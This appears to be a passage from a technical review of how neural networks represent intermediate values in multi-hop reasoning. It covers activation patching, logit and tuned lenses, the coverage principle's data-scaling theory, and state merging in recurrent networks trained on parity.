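A swap made too early in the network is uninformative. If the state at "author" still represents only *Becoming* and the relation, and later layers look up Michelle from it, the answer after the swap will still be 1964, even if the two routes lead to quite different states for her.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which is mainly about word problems, includes a two-hop check that shows how the layer matters. The pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B had to go from a city to its country and then to the country's capital. A replacement state from a city in the same country left the answer unchanged in 99% of cases. A state from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital at these rates:

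| Layer of the swap | Answer changes to the other capital |
|---|---|
| 4–12 | 82–84% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 24 | 0% |

By layer 24, the second hop was complete and a swap at the city's position came too late. At layer 4, the state may still represent the city more than the country, so the 99% figure doesn't establish that the model represents a country the same way for all its cities.

Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing a layer at which the first hop seems complete. At the r1 position, their network already assigned the bridge entity a high probability by layer 5, and the second hop began in later layers.

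Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, ran both kinds of swap on much longer questions. Their main network here is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. It has a block of four layers, which it used six times to answer questions with ten hops. The researchers replaced either the whole state or only part of it:

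h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps only the directions that a linear probe uses to tell entities apart. The rest of the original state h is unchanged.

When the replacement represented the same entity but came from a different chain of relations, the network's answer stayed the same in 98.3–99.5% of cases with whole-state swaps and 99.6–99.9% with partial swaps. These figures are for swaps in loops 2 to 5, with the remaining relations unchanged. When the replacement represented a different entity, partial swaps in the same loops produced the answer implied by the new entity in 79–97% of cases. Swapping an equally large component along random directions produced that answer 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points less often.

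The whole-state swaps also replaced any trace of the earlier relations, and this hardly ever changed the answer. The states may still differ as vectors, but the differences have little effect on the later computation. An additive code would fit this result. However, Massoli and colleagues kept only pairs in which probes had confidently identified every entity up to the point of the swap, which would have excluded any states with an unusual form that the probes couldn't read.

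Patching can also repair a wrong answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes pretrained models that learned a new fact through fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. Qwen2.5 models then answered only 21–28% of 213 two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 54–55% when the researchers replaced the bridge entity's state with one the original model formed while reading a neutral sentence about that entity. Substituting a state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. In many of the failed cases, the model could therefore complete the second hop once the bridge entity's state had its usual form.

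### Reading the value with the logit lens

Researchers often skip patching and try to read b from a hidden state with the logit lens. Zhang and colleagues write the probability that it gives to a token x for a state h as

p(x) = softmax(E · LayerNorm(h)) at x

LayerNorm puts the state on a standard scale, E is the network's output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If Michelle has the highest probability at "wife", this suggests that the network has identified her, but it doesn't show that the network uses this state to answer the two-hop question.

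Ye and colleagues tested how closely the two are related. They read the layer 5 state at r1 in two ways. Immediate probing applies the output layer directly to the state. Full-run probing inserts the state into a random question, runs the remaining layers, and reads the result. They did this in three phases of training. In phase I the network had only memorised its examples, in phase II it could answer Test-II questions, and in phase III it could also answer Test-OI questions, which start from an out-of-distribution fact. The table gives the percentage of states from which they could read the correct bridge entity.

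| First-hop fact | Method | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Immediate | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | Immediate | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| In-distribution | Full run | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | Full run | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that being able to decode an entity does not explain when reasoning emerges. The in-distribution results support this well. In phase I, the lens decoded the entity from 92% of states, but patching those states into other questions almost never worked.

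The evidence from out-of-distribution facts is more mixed. Ye and colleagues report no significant gap between the two kinds of fact in phase II, even though the network could answer Test-II questions and not Test-OI ones. This fits the full-run figures (99.9% and 98.6%) better than the immediate ones (98.8% and 81.3%). The immediate figure for out-of-distribution facts rose to 99.8% in phase III, when the network learned to answer Test-OI questions, so for these facts decodability at layer 5 improved along with reasoning. But 81% was already high for a network that still failed on Test-OI, so most of those states must have been decodable when the network could not yet use them.

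The entity was readable so early because these networks also train on single facts such as "Barack, wife", which share their state at "wife" with the two-hop questions. Learning the single fact pushes that state towards the token for Michelle. Full-run probing is therefore close to asking the network for Barack's wife, and we would expect a high score from a network that has memorised its facts, even if it has not learned to combine them.

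### Grouped states that match no token

Standard training in the experiments of Chang and colleagues has no such examples, which limits what the logit lens can find. Suppose we swap the names of the values 3 and 4 wherever f1 outputs them and wherever f2 takes them as its first input. Every training example stays the same, so no network could learn from this data which token names which value, and the logit lens could find the right token only by luck. The network can still group its states perfectly and use them to answer new questions.

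The lens succeeded only when the experiment added all 2,500 single-step examples and used one table for both steps. After 40,000 passes through the training data, the states at x2 in layers 3 to 8 matched the token for b. With standard training, no state at any layer or position matched it.

The paper describes its score inconsistently. It calls the score the mean reciprocal rank, which normally averages 1 divided by the position of the correct token in the lens's ranking, so the best possible score is 1. But the text first treats a low score as a good match and then describes the matching network's score as very high. The figure's caption gives that network a score of 0 in layers 3 to 8 and calls this strong alignment. A true mean reciprocal rank can't be 0, so the figure probably shows the rank itself, counted from 0. If so, the very high scores after standard training mean a poor match,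 as we would expect from the exchange of names.

Ye and colleagues found states that the lens could read before the network could use them, while Chang and colleagues found states that the network used but the lens could not read. The difference is probably due to the single-step examples. Training on them encourages the state to resemble a token, while training on two-hop examples encourages the network to use the state in a second step, and a network can learn either without the other.

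Two further experiments by Ye and colleagues support this explanation. In one, they removed some in-distribution atomic facts from training but kept the two-hop questions built from them. The network learned to answer single-step questions about the removed facts at about the same time as Test-II questions. Other atomic facts with the same answer remained in training, so the network could use them to learn to link the states for that entity to its token.

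In the other experiment, Ye and colleagues removed all the in-distribution atomic facts, leaving only the out-of-distribution ones. The network answered some of the missing questions early on, but then lost this ability while its accuracy on Test-II continued to rise. They take this as evidence that the network tends toward a form that the output layer can't decode. It may instead have had no strong tendency either way. Their usual data split would leave only 2,000 atomic facts for 2,000 entities, which may be too few to keep the other states close to the tokens.

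A lens with trained weights can read some states that the ordinary logit lens cannot. The logit lens applies the network's output layer directly to a state, while the tuned lens first applies a linear adjustment learned for each depth. Massoli and colleagues compared the two on looped transformers that had memorised invented biographies. They measured, in bits, how much better each lens predicted a fact than uniform guessing would, so a negative score is worse than guessing. After the first loop, the logit lens scored between −94.1 and −1.2 bits, depending on the network, while the tuned lens scored between −0.6 and 5.3. By the last loop, the tuned lens reached about 8.9 bits.

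Because a tuned lens is trained on labelled examples, it could learn the facts from those examples instead of reading them from the network. Massoli and colleagues checked this by training the lens on some people and testing it on others. The lens worked nearly as well on new people as on those it was trained on, provided the network had memorised their biographies. It did worse than guessing on people absent from the network's training data. To read an intermediate value, the lens, like any trained probe, would also need to be tested on reasoning paths left out of its own training.

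## How shared contexts in the training data create groups

In standard training on the two-hop task, the network learns about b only from the final answers, yet it develops similar states for pairs that have the same b. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains this grouping by shared contexts. If two pairs give the same answer whenever the same third token follows them, a learner can treat them as the same. The paper's later version is titled *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

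The theory uses only the training data, so it can predict before training which new inputs a network could answer, which of those it should learn first and how much data it needs.

### Equivalence and coverage

The theory splits an input into a fragment, such as the first two tokens, and a context, which is whatever remains. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent in a training set if:

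1. at least k contexts occur in training with both fragments, and
2. the two fragments give the same answer in every context they share.

Suppose training includes (1, 2, 3) and (3, 5, 3), both with the answer 1. If 3 is the only final token that follows both pairs, (1, 2) and (3, 5) are 1-equivalent. To be 2-equivalent, they would also need to have the same answer with a second final token. If their answers differ in even one shared context, they are not equivalent, however many other answers match. Two pairs can have the same b and still not be equivalent in this sense, because they may never appear in the same context during training.

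A learner that has found two equivalent fragments can swap one for the other, even in a context where it has seen only one of them. Chang and colleagues represent these swaps as a substitution graph. Every possible input is a point in the graph, and a link joins two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. An input is covered if a chain of links leads from it to a training example. The set of covered inputs is the k-coverage of the training set.

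The coverage principle is that a learner with no other way to generalise can't be relied on outside this set, because the training data place no constraint on its answers there. Since coverage depends only on the data, a program can compute it in three stages:

1. For every choice of positions, record which fragments occur there, in which contexts and with which answers.
2. Compare every two fragments at the same positions. If they are k-equivalent, link the inputs that differ only by these fragments, for every possible context.
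3. Collect all inputs that a chain of links connects to a training example.

The published pseudocode for the second stage adds links only in contexts that appear with both fragments in the training data. Taken literally, it would never extend to new inputs, but the paper's definition requires links in all contexts.

### An example with four training inputs

The earlier table for f1 gives b = 4 for the pairs (1, 2), (3, 5) and (5, 2). Suppose that f2(4, 1) = 5, and that training consists of four examples:

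| Training input | Answer |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 |
| (3, 5, 3) | 1 |
| (3, 5, 5) | 2 |
| (5, 2, 1) | 5 |

With k = 1, the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 5) are equivalent because they lead to the same answer when followed by the final token 3. The pair (5, 2) occurs only with the final token 1, which follows neither of the other pairs, so (5, 2) has no equivalent. No fragments at other positions are equivalent. For example, the final tokens 3 and 5 both follow (3, 5) but lead to different answers.

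The inputs (1, 2, 5) and (5, 2, 5) are both absent from training, and both have the answer 2. The input (1, 2, 5) is covered, since swapping (1, 2) for (3, 5) turns it into a training example with the same answer. No swap leads from (5, 2, 5) to a training example, so it is uncovered, even though training uses both of its steps, f1(5, 2) in the last example and f2(4, 5) in the third. The usual in-domain test would therefore include both inputs, although the theory predicts success only on (1, 2, 5).

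Adding (1, 2, 1), with the answer 5, to the training data changes this, because (5, 2) and (1, 2) then agree when the final token is 1. The pairs (5, 2) and (3, 5) still share no context, but a chain now links (5, 2, 5) to (1, 2, 5) and then to (3, 5, 5), so (5, 2, 5) is covered.

The extra example also creates a false equivalence. As first tokens, 1 and 5 now share one context, in which 2 and 1 follow, and both lead to the same output there. With k = 1, a learner would treat them as interchangeable first tokens, but f1(1, 5) is 2 and f1(5, 5) is 3. Requiring k = 2 removes this error but also the correct links, because no two fragments in such a small training set share two contexts.

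### Accuracy and grouping rise with the evidence

In the main experiment, Chang and colleagues used 50 tokens and trained their 8-layer GPT-2 on 10,000 examples for up to 50,000 passes through the data. With 70% of the table entries in use, each seen pair could appear in training with about 35 final tokens, and on average it appeared with about 6 of them.

With this much data, every in-domain test input is covered at k = 1, and 5,000 examples would be enough for that. Chang and colleagues compare test inputs by their k-cutoff, the highest k at which an input is covered. (The paper defines it as the lowest such k, but its example uses the highest.) The network learned inputs with a high cutoff much sooner than those with a low cutoff, which lagged even after long training.

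The model's hidden states followed the same pattern. For each group of inputs, the table gives the largest intra-inter cosine gap (IICG) for b at any layer and position.

| k-cutoff | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 0 (uncovered) | 0.00 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 or more | 0.50 |

Why isn't one shared context enough? Chance agreement is a likely reason. Two different values of b give the same answer for a given final token about once in 50 times, and a network compares each pair with many others. From the size of the training set, we can estimate how many links a typical pair has to other pairs:

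| Required shared contexts | Links to pairs with the same b | Links to pairs with a different b |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | about 21 | about 12 |
| k = 2 | about 8 | fewer than 0.1 |

A learner that merged pairs after one shared context would therefore often merge different values. The network's slow progress on inputs with little evidence may be a sensible response to ambiguous data. Coverage at k = 1 also doesn't guarantee a right answer, since the chain may pass through a false link.

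On uncovered inputs, accuracy stayed at 1 in 50, the rate for guessing. This is weak evidence for the theory, although Chang and colleagues take it as confirmation. These inputs came from the control set, in which every input needs a random table entry that training never used. The experiment had no in-domain inputs like (5, 2, 5), where training supplies both steps but no link.

The gap of 0.00 has a similar explanation, because the training data contains no information about b for a pair that never occurs. Inputs that are uncovered only because of their second step should still group at x2, since the state there doesn't depend on x3. So the 0.00 suggests that nearly all the uncovered inputs in this measurement had a new first step.

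The differences among covered inputs are more informative, but they have another possible cause. A pair can share three contexts with another pair only if it occurs with at least three final tokens. Inputs with a high k-cutoff therefore tend to contain pairs that appeared more often in training, and that frequency alone might lead to faster learning and tighter groups. An experiment could separate the two causes by training on every pair equally often and varying only how much its final tokens overlap with those of other pairs with the same b. If overlap still predicted accuracy and grouping, the case for shared contexts would be much stronger.

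### Tasks with three lookups

Chang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two tasks with four input tokens and three random tables. In the parallel two-hop task, two separate lookups feed a third:

t = f3(f1(x1, x2), f2(x3, x4))

In the three-hop task, each lookup feeds the next:

t = f3(f2(f1(x1, x2), x3), x4)

Each task has two intermediate values, and the theory applies to both. In both tasks, b1 is f1(x1, x2). In the parallel task, b2 is f2(x3, x4), while in the three-hop task, b2 is f2(b1, x3). For example, training in the three-hop task can show that two pairs (x1, x2) are equivalent if they give the same output when followed by the same x3 and x4. It can also show that two triples (x1, x2, x3) are equivalent if they give the same output when followed by the same x4.

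With 50 tokens and enough data for the networks to generalise, states in the middle layers grouped by both values. In the parallel task, the states grouped by b1 at x2 and x3 and by b2 at x4. In the three-hop task, Chang and colleagues report that the states grouped by both values at x3.

In the parallel task, grouping by b1 appears at x3 even though x3 plays no part in computing b1. The network must have carried information about b1 forward from the earlier positions, in a form that depended largely on the value rather than on the particular pair.

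### How much data full coverage takes

If grouping depends on shared contexts, a network needs enough training examples for the contexts to overlap. Chang and colleagues proved how the required number of examples grows with the number of tokens. Their result for the two-hop task follows from a short calculation. Let n be the number of tokens and N the number of training examples. We can leave out the 70% limit on table entries because it changes the number of examples needed but not its rate of growth.

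1. There are n³ possible inputs, so training includes any given one with a probability of about N/n³.
2. A given final token occurs with both of two pairs with probability (N/n³)². There are n final tokens, so the two pairs share N²/n⁵ contexts on average.
3. When this average is small, the probability that they share at least k contexts is roughly (N²/n⁵)ᵏ.
4. About n pairs have the same b, so each pair has about n·(N²/n⁵)ᵏ links to others in its group.
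5. The links join the whole group together once this number is about 1.

Setting n·(N²/n⁵)ᵏ to 1 and solving for N gives

N = n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and 2.33 for k = 3, approaching 2.5 as k grows. Once the pairs for a value form one connected group, the answer for any one pair with a given final token carries over to the rest. Full coverage therefore doesn't require every pair to share a context directly with every other pair that has the same b.

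The calculation omits a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. This factor is needed because the average number of links must be somewhat above 1 before every pair has at least one link. The full proof treats final tokens as items that are assigned to pairs at random in training, and it links two pairs if they share at least k items. The resulting graphs are called random intersection graphs, and mathematicians had already worked out when they become connected. A fixed total number of examples makes the draws slightly dependent, so the proof first replaces that total with an independent random count for each input.

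Chang and colleagues also prove that, for k of at least 2, a smaller training set won't give full coverage for some two-hop tasks. This part of the proof assumes that any two different values happen to agree in fewer than k contexts. In a random table for 50 tokens, the two most similar values typically agree in five or six contexts, so k = 2 doesn't strictly meet the assumption. But false links are rare at k = 2, so the result probably still holds approximately.

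As the number of tokens grows, the required number of examples rises, but it becomes a smaller share of all possible inputs. With an exponent of 2.25, going from 50 tokens to 200 multiplies the required number of examples by about 23 and the number of possible inputs by 64.

### The measured exponents

To test the prediction, Chang and colleagues trained networks on tasks with 50 to 200 tokens. For each number of tokens, they looked for the smallest training set that gave 99% accuracy on the in-domain test within 100 passes of reaching 99% on the training data. With 50 tokens, performance on the two-hop task changed from failure to complete success near 20,000 examples. This sharp change is consistent with the idea that success depends on connected groups, because random graphs tend to become connected over a narrow range of densities.

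This threshold depends partly on the time limit. The network in the main experiment had only 10,000 examples, but it generalised to many test inputs after far longer training. The theory does not include training time, so it cannot predict how quickly a network will use a given amount of evidence.

Chang and colleagues then estimated the exponent from how the required training set grew. The table gives their results by network size. Mamba is a network that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

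| Network | Two-hop | Parallel two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 68 million parameters | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| GPT-2, 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| Mamba | 2.00 | not reported | not reported |

The main text of the paper gives the same 2.26 for the two-hop task but slightly different values for the others, 2.43 for parallel two-hop and 2.58 for three-hop. It does not explain the difference.

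The two-hop exponent of 2.26 is very close to the predicted 2.25 for k = 2, and it hardly changed between the 96-million and 1.5-billion-parameter networks. Chang and colleagues conclude that the requirement comes mainly from the data rather than the network's capacity. Halving the learning rate, reducing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or loosening the accuracy criterion made no significant difference.

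The match with k = 2 is less precise than it looks. For each training set that succeeded, Chang and colleagues checked that training failed with 75% as many examples, so the true threshold could be up to a quarter lower. Over the range from 50 to 200 tokens, an error of that size at one end could change the exponent by about 0.2, so the result is compatible with k = 2 and with larger values. For Mamba, training was unstable with more than 100 tokens. The shorter range allows an error of about 0.4, so its exponent of 2.00 is weak evidence about k.

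An exponent of at least 2 is also expected under any theory, because the tables are random, so every learner has to see each pair at least once, and the number of pairs grows as n². The theory is needed only to explain the amount above 2. In the 96-million-parameter network that amount is 0.26, not much more than the possible measurement error. Testing a wider range of token counts would make the comparison more decisive.

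The exponent can be the same across network sizes even if the networks need different amounts of data. For example, if a larger network needed half as many examples as a smaller one at every number of tokens, both would have the same exponent.

Chang and colleagues prove their theorem only for the two-hop task, and they suggest that extra steps add relationships the data must cover. We can extend the calculation to the tasks with four input tokens. There the context of (x1, x2) consists of two tokens, so there are n² possible contexts and n⁴ possible inputs. Two pairs share N²/n⁶ contexts on average, and linking all the pairs for a value of b1 requires N to grow as

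N = n^(3 − 0.5/k)

This gives an exponent of 2.5 for k = 1 and 2.75 for k = 2. The measured exponents are between these values for the three-hop task and below both for the parallel task. If the difference is real, networks learn the parallel task from less data than the strict definition of equivalence implies.

One possible reason is that the definition counts a context as shared only if its tokens match exactly. In the parallel task, (x3, x4) affects the answer only through b2. Once a network has started to group these pairs, it could treat two contexts with the same b2 as one, which would give it more evidence about (x1, x2). In the three-hop task, x3 and x4 enter at different steps, so the network can't simplify the context this way. This explanation is tentative because of the measurement error, but it would be easy to test by tracking which of the two groupings forms first.

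### Other ways to generalise

Random tables exclude regularities that most real tasks have. Since 3 + 8 equals 8 + 3, a network that learns to ignore the order of the numbers can add a pair in an order that it never saw. It would then succeed on inputs that shared contexts alone might not cover. Chang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalisation:

| Kind | What the network uses | Example |
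|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence | Fragments that agree in shared contexts | Treating (1, 2) and (3, 5) alike |
| Function properties | A regularity within one function | x + y = y + x, or an input that never affects the answer |
| Shared operator | The same function at several steps | One table of facts that serves both hops |

Only functional equivalence can help when the tables are random and separate. Recurrent networks are well suited to sharing an operator because they apply the same weights at every step. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so what it learns about a function in one layer is not automatically available in another.

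The three kinds also make the theory hard to refute outside controlled experiments. When a network succeeds on uncovered inputs, Chang and colleagues attribute the success to function properties or a shared operator rather than counting it against the theory. This is reasonable for addition, but in a task where all three kinds could play a part, almost any success would fit the theory. Chang and colleagues propose tests to tell the kinds apart, such as removing coverage from the training data, checking for specific algebraic regularities, and comparing networks with and without shared weights.

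With random tables, there are fewer ways to explain a failed prediction. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a network that reliably answers uncovered inputs like (5, 2, 5), where training supplies both steps. In principle, a network could do this by elimination. In the four-example training set, (5, 2, 1) has the answer 5. If further examples showed that pairs with b = 1, 2, 3 or 5 all give some other answer when the final token is 1, a learner could use the fact that there are only five values to infer that (5, 2) has b = 4. It could then answer (5, 2, 5) without ever seeing (5, 2) share a context with another pair for 4. The theory assumes that the network doesn't make this kind of inference, and the published experiments don't test that assumption. A training set of 1,000 or 2,500 examples would leave more in-domain inputs uncovered, though with so little data a network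 might fail on all new inputs for other reasons.

The theory would also be doubtful if overlap between contexts made no difference once every pair occurred equally often, or if networks kept failing on inputs with plenty of evidence.

Pruthi and colleagues found that small networks handled new sequences of functions mainly when training included an equivalent sequence. They also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, on predicting the output of computer programs, and adding equivalent combinations to its fine-tuning data significantly improved its accuracy on unseen ones. These results support the broader idea that models trained on final answers generalise by recognising things that behave alike. But the equivalence is between tasks, not fragments of an input, so the results don't show how the models represent an intermediate value.

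Chang and colleagues also use their theory to explain some known weaknesses of large language models. Rare facts occur in few contexts, so a model has little evidence about what they are equivalent to. In the "reversal curse", a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". They argue that this happens because statements in one direction provide no shared contexts for the other. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments covered only short inputs of fixed length, with single-token answers and artificial tables. Models also get less practice on rare facts, which could explain the weakness instead, and the main experiment leaves the same alternative open.

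The theory also explains little about the training process. It identifies pairs that a learner could treat as the same, but a network starts with different vectors for the members of each pair, and training has to bring those vectors together.

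## How training merges separate states in recurrent networks

Shared contexts show which inputs a network could treat alike, but not how training brings their hidden states together. Researchers understand this process best in recurrent networks, where each new symbol updates a single hidden state:

h′ = f_h(h, x)

y = f_y(h′)

Here h is the old state, x is the new symbol, h′ is the new state and y is the output. The function f_h is the same at every step, so if two sequences lead to exactly the same state, the network will give the same outputs for both whenever the same symbols follow.

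### The parity task and finite automata

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on the streaming parity task. The input is a sequence of zeros and ones, and the correct output is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The sequences 1, 10, 111 and 01011 look different, but each has an odd number of ones. Adding the same symbols to all of them always gives the same correct output. Parity is therefore a value that many inputs lead to, like b in the two-hop task, except that here it is also the target output, so training labels it directly.

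A finite automaton is a simple machine that can solve this task. It has a fixed set of states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol. For parity, two states are enough, and the machine starts in "even":

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Odd | Even |

Some tasks need more states, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem identifies those states. Two beginnings of a sequence lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when no continuation distinguishes them (summarised in Park and Choi, 2026, *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*). Functional equivalence is a similar relation, restricted to the contexts that occur in training.

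### From a full tree to a finite automaton

The main network of van Rossem and Saxe had one recurrent layer of 100 units and trained on every sequence of up to 10 symbols. After each pass through the data, the researchers extracted an automaton from it:

1. Record the hidden state after every training sequence.
2. Count two hidden states as one if the distance between them is below 1% of the standard deviation of all the states.
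3. For each remaining state, record the network's output and the state that follows each symbol.

At first, the small initial weights produced only a few states, with random outputs. As the network learned the training data, the automaton grew into a full tree, with a separate state for each of the 2,047 sequences (including the empty one). Such a tree stores the answers but contains no rule for an eleventh symbol. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. The error then fell suddenly at all lengths, and the network stayed accurate on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

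Merging can have this effect when each state of the extracted automaton contains only sequences of one parity and the training data tests every transition. Each new symbol then takes the automaton from one state with the right parity to another, however long the sequence is.

The paper's condition is weaker and requires training on all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton (two for parity). This isn't enough if the learned automaton has extra states. For parity, a finite machine could fit all the training data by answering correctly on sequences of up to two symbols, yet output 0 for all longer ones.

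Merged states are close together but not identical, so small differences could grow over a long sequence. The result at 10,000 symbols suggests that they did not. Van Rossem and Saxe also checked whether all the hidden states were moving closer together, which would bring more pairs within the fixed cutoff. The average distance between states never decreased, so this doesn't explain the merging.

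### Why gradient descent brings states together

Suppose a network should output 1 for the sequences 10 and 111, but so far does so only for 10. Nearby states have similar outputs, so moving the state for 111 towards the state for 10 moves the output for 111 towards 1. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its error, can therefore move the two states together.

Training can also correct the error by changing the output function so that it no longer depends on the difference between the states. Both outputs would then be right, but the states would stay separate. Van Rossem and Saxe built a model of two nearby states to work out which of these happens.

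The model replaces the two states with vectors h1 and h2 that training can move freely. For each of the N continuations in the training data, it has a separate smooth function from the state to the final prediction. Close to the two states, function i is approximately linear, with a matrix Dᵢ, so the two predictions differ by Dᵢ(h2 − h1). We can follow the model with two quantities:

d = ‖h2 − h1‖²

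s = average over i of ‖Dᵢ(h2 − h1)‖² / d

The first is the squared distance between the states, and the second measures how sensitive the predictions are to that distance. If the targets agree for every continuation, the equations for gradient descent on the squared error imply that

s − s₀ = r(d − d₀), with r = τ_h / (N·τ_y)

where d₀ and s₀ are the starting values, and 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are the effective learning rates of the states and the output functions. Both quantities fall together during training, and they stop when the two predictions match, which happens when either one reaches zero. If d gets there first, the states merge. If s does, the states stay apart and the output functions ignore the difference. Setting d to zero shows that merging requires

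d₀ < N·(τ_y / τ_h)·s₀

A larger N favours merging because each output function learns from only one continuation, while the states receive corrections from all of them.

When some targets disagree, the final squared distance is

d_final = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B)

with A = d₀ − N·(τ_y / τ_h)·s₀ and B = N·(τ_y / τ_h) times the average squared difference between the targets. Any disagreement makes B positive, so the distance can't reach zero.

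### The merger condition

The starting values depend on the network's initial weights. If these are small, each application of f_h reduces the distance between two states, on average by some factor G below 1. States that follow long sequences have gone through more of these reductions, so they start closer together. The same shrinkage makes predictions less sensitive when a continuation is long. van Rossem and Saxe approximate d₀ as proportional to Gᵐ and s₀ as proportional to Gⁿ. Two states then merge if all their future target outputs agree and

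C < N·G^(n−m)

where:

- C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's architecture;
- N is the number of continuations in the training data that the two sequences share;
- G is the average shrinkage factor at the start of training;
- n is the length of the shortest continuation;
- m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences.

In the parity task, two sequences of equal length m share N = 2^(11−m) − 1 continuations, including the empty one, so n is 0. If G were 0.1, the right-hand side would be 10,230 for sequences of one symbol and 6.3 million for sequences of five, so longer sequences would merge more easily even though they share fewer continuations. This holds only if G is below about one half, because each extra symbol roughly halves N.

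The condition predicts that states merge only with enough data and small enough initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both. Every network learned its training set, but accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough.

In the two-hop task, m is 2 and n is 1 for every pair (x1, x2), so only N varies, where N is the number of final tokens that two pairs share in training. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that states grouped more tightly when there were more shared contexts, although their main networks were transformers. If x2 also affects the answer directly, pairs with the same b can have different targets, so their states cannot merge completely.

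Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, found a related effect in networks without recurrence. Each network received a position s and a move a, and had to predict the new position s + a. When training included long moves, the last hidden layer arranged its states by the new position. When training included only short moves, this arrangement did not appear, even though the network could still predict correctly. The move length needed to produce the arrangement grew in proportion to the number of positions. Longer moves give starting positions more predictions in common, much as a larger N does. But Ratzon and Barak attribute the result to deep networks' tendency towards low-dimensional solutions, and the states are organised by the answer itself rather than by an intermediate value.

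### Why the tree comes first

In the two-state model, the distance between agreeing states only falls, so the model does not explain why the parity network first separates them into a full tree. In a second version, the two states can move at different speeds, so agreeing states can move apart before they merge.

A change to f_h affects a state once for every symbol in its sequence, so states for longer sequences should change faster. As expected, pairs with a large difference in length more often moved apart before merging than other pairs did. Pairs that had first moved apart accounted for the whole fall in the number of states during the second phase.

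The model leaves out noise, regularisation and interactions among more than two states. But its linear approximation was fairly accurate. For pairs that merged, the linear part of the output function was on average at least ten times as large as the next term throughout training. The same broad pattern of growth and merging appeared with a different activation function, with a jump added to the output function, and in tasks based on random automata with up to seven states.

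### States that agree but never merge

In the parity experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the two states in every pair agreed on every future output. This fits the merger condition but is a weak test of it. Once the training error is near zero, two almost identical states can hardly have different correct outputs, so nearly any explanation of merging would predict the same result. The effects of sequence length, data and initial weights are better evidence for the model.

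Many agreeing pairs never merged. The 2,047 training sequences form about a million pairs with the same parity, so if the count refers to a single network, only about a tenth of them merged. No pair that included a short sequence merged, as the condition predicts. Some pairs of longer sequences also stayed apart, possibly because their states never came close enough to affect each other.

The final automaton therefore had many more than two states. It might, for example, have several states for "even", each with output 0 and correct transitions. Van Rossem and Saxe simplified it with Hopcroft's algorithm, which combines states that give the same outputs whatever input follows, and obtained the two-state machine in the table above. So we should expect redundant states even in a network that generalises perfectly.

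This matters for tests of whether a network has a unified representation. A network with several vectors for one value may get a modest score for grouping even though swapping the vectors would leave its answers unchanged. The failed networks in *CTL++* also had more than one vector for a value, but the functions in each group were trained only on their own group's version. Redundant states in the parity network do no harm because each leads to correct states after either symbol.

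*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) had earlier reported signs of merging in recurrent networks trained to recognise seven simple artificial languages. Merrill and Tsilivis built a tree of example strings and merged two of its states if their hidden vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 and either both or neither marked a valid string. The networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. With further training, the number of states in the extracted automaton tended to fall for six of the seven languages, despite some sudden increases.

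Merrill and Tsilivis suggested that growing weights push each unit's output towards its minimum or maximum, which leaves fewer possible states. Outputs in their networks were limited to between −1 and 1. This saturation can't be the only cause of merging, because the units in the main parity network had no upper limit on their output.

### Why fixed features are not enough

Merging changes the network's internal features. A result about kernel models, whose features stay fixed, shows why this matters. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these models on transitive equivalence, a task in which six items are split into two hidden classes, such as {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. The model receives a pair of items and must decide whether they belong to the same class. After learning that A matches B and B matches C, it should infer that A matches C.

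For a new pair, a kernel model can only add the two items' separate scores, f1(z1) + f2(z2). Suppose that a positive output means "same class" and that the test includes these four new pairs:

| Pair | Required output |
|---|---|
| A and C | f1(A) + f2(C) > 0 |
| D and F | f1(D) + f2(F) > 0 |
| A and F | f1(A) + f2(F) < 0 |
| D and C | f1(D) + f2(C) < 0 |

Adding the first two lines shows that f1(A) + f2(C) + f1(D) + f2(F) must be positive, but adding the last two shows that the same total must be negative. No scores can satisfy both conditions, however heavily training weights the pairs in the training data.

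Lippl and Stachenfeld trained the same kind of network with either large or small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights stayed close to a kernel model and failed to generalise. Training changed the features much more in networks with small initial weights, and these answered the new pairs correctly. Each of their hidden units ended up with identical weights for items in the same class, so the network treated A and C alike without having seen them together. The merger condition also requires small initial weights.

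Chains of links in the coverage theory, such as the one from (5, 2) through (1, 2) to (3, 5), depend on the same kind of inference. The kernel result suggests that a network needs to learn features to follow these chains, but the proof does not cover trained transformers, whose features change.

### A shared part inside states that vary

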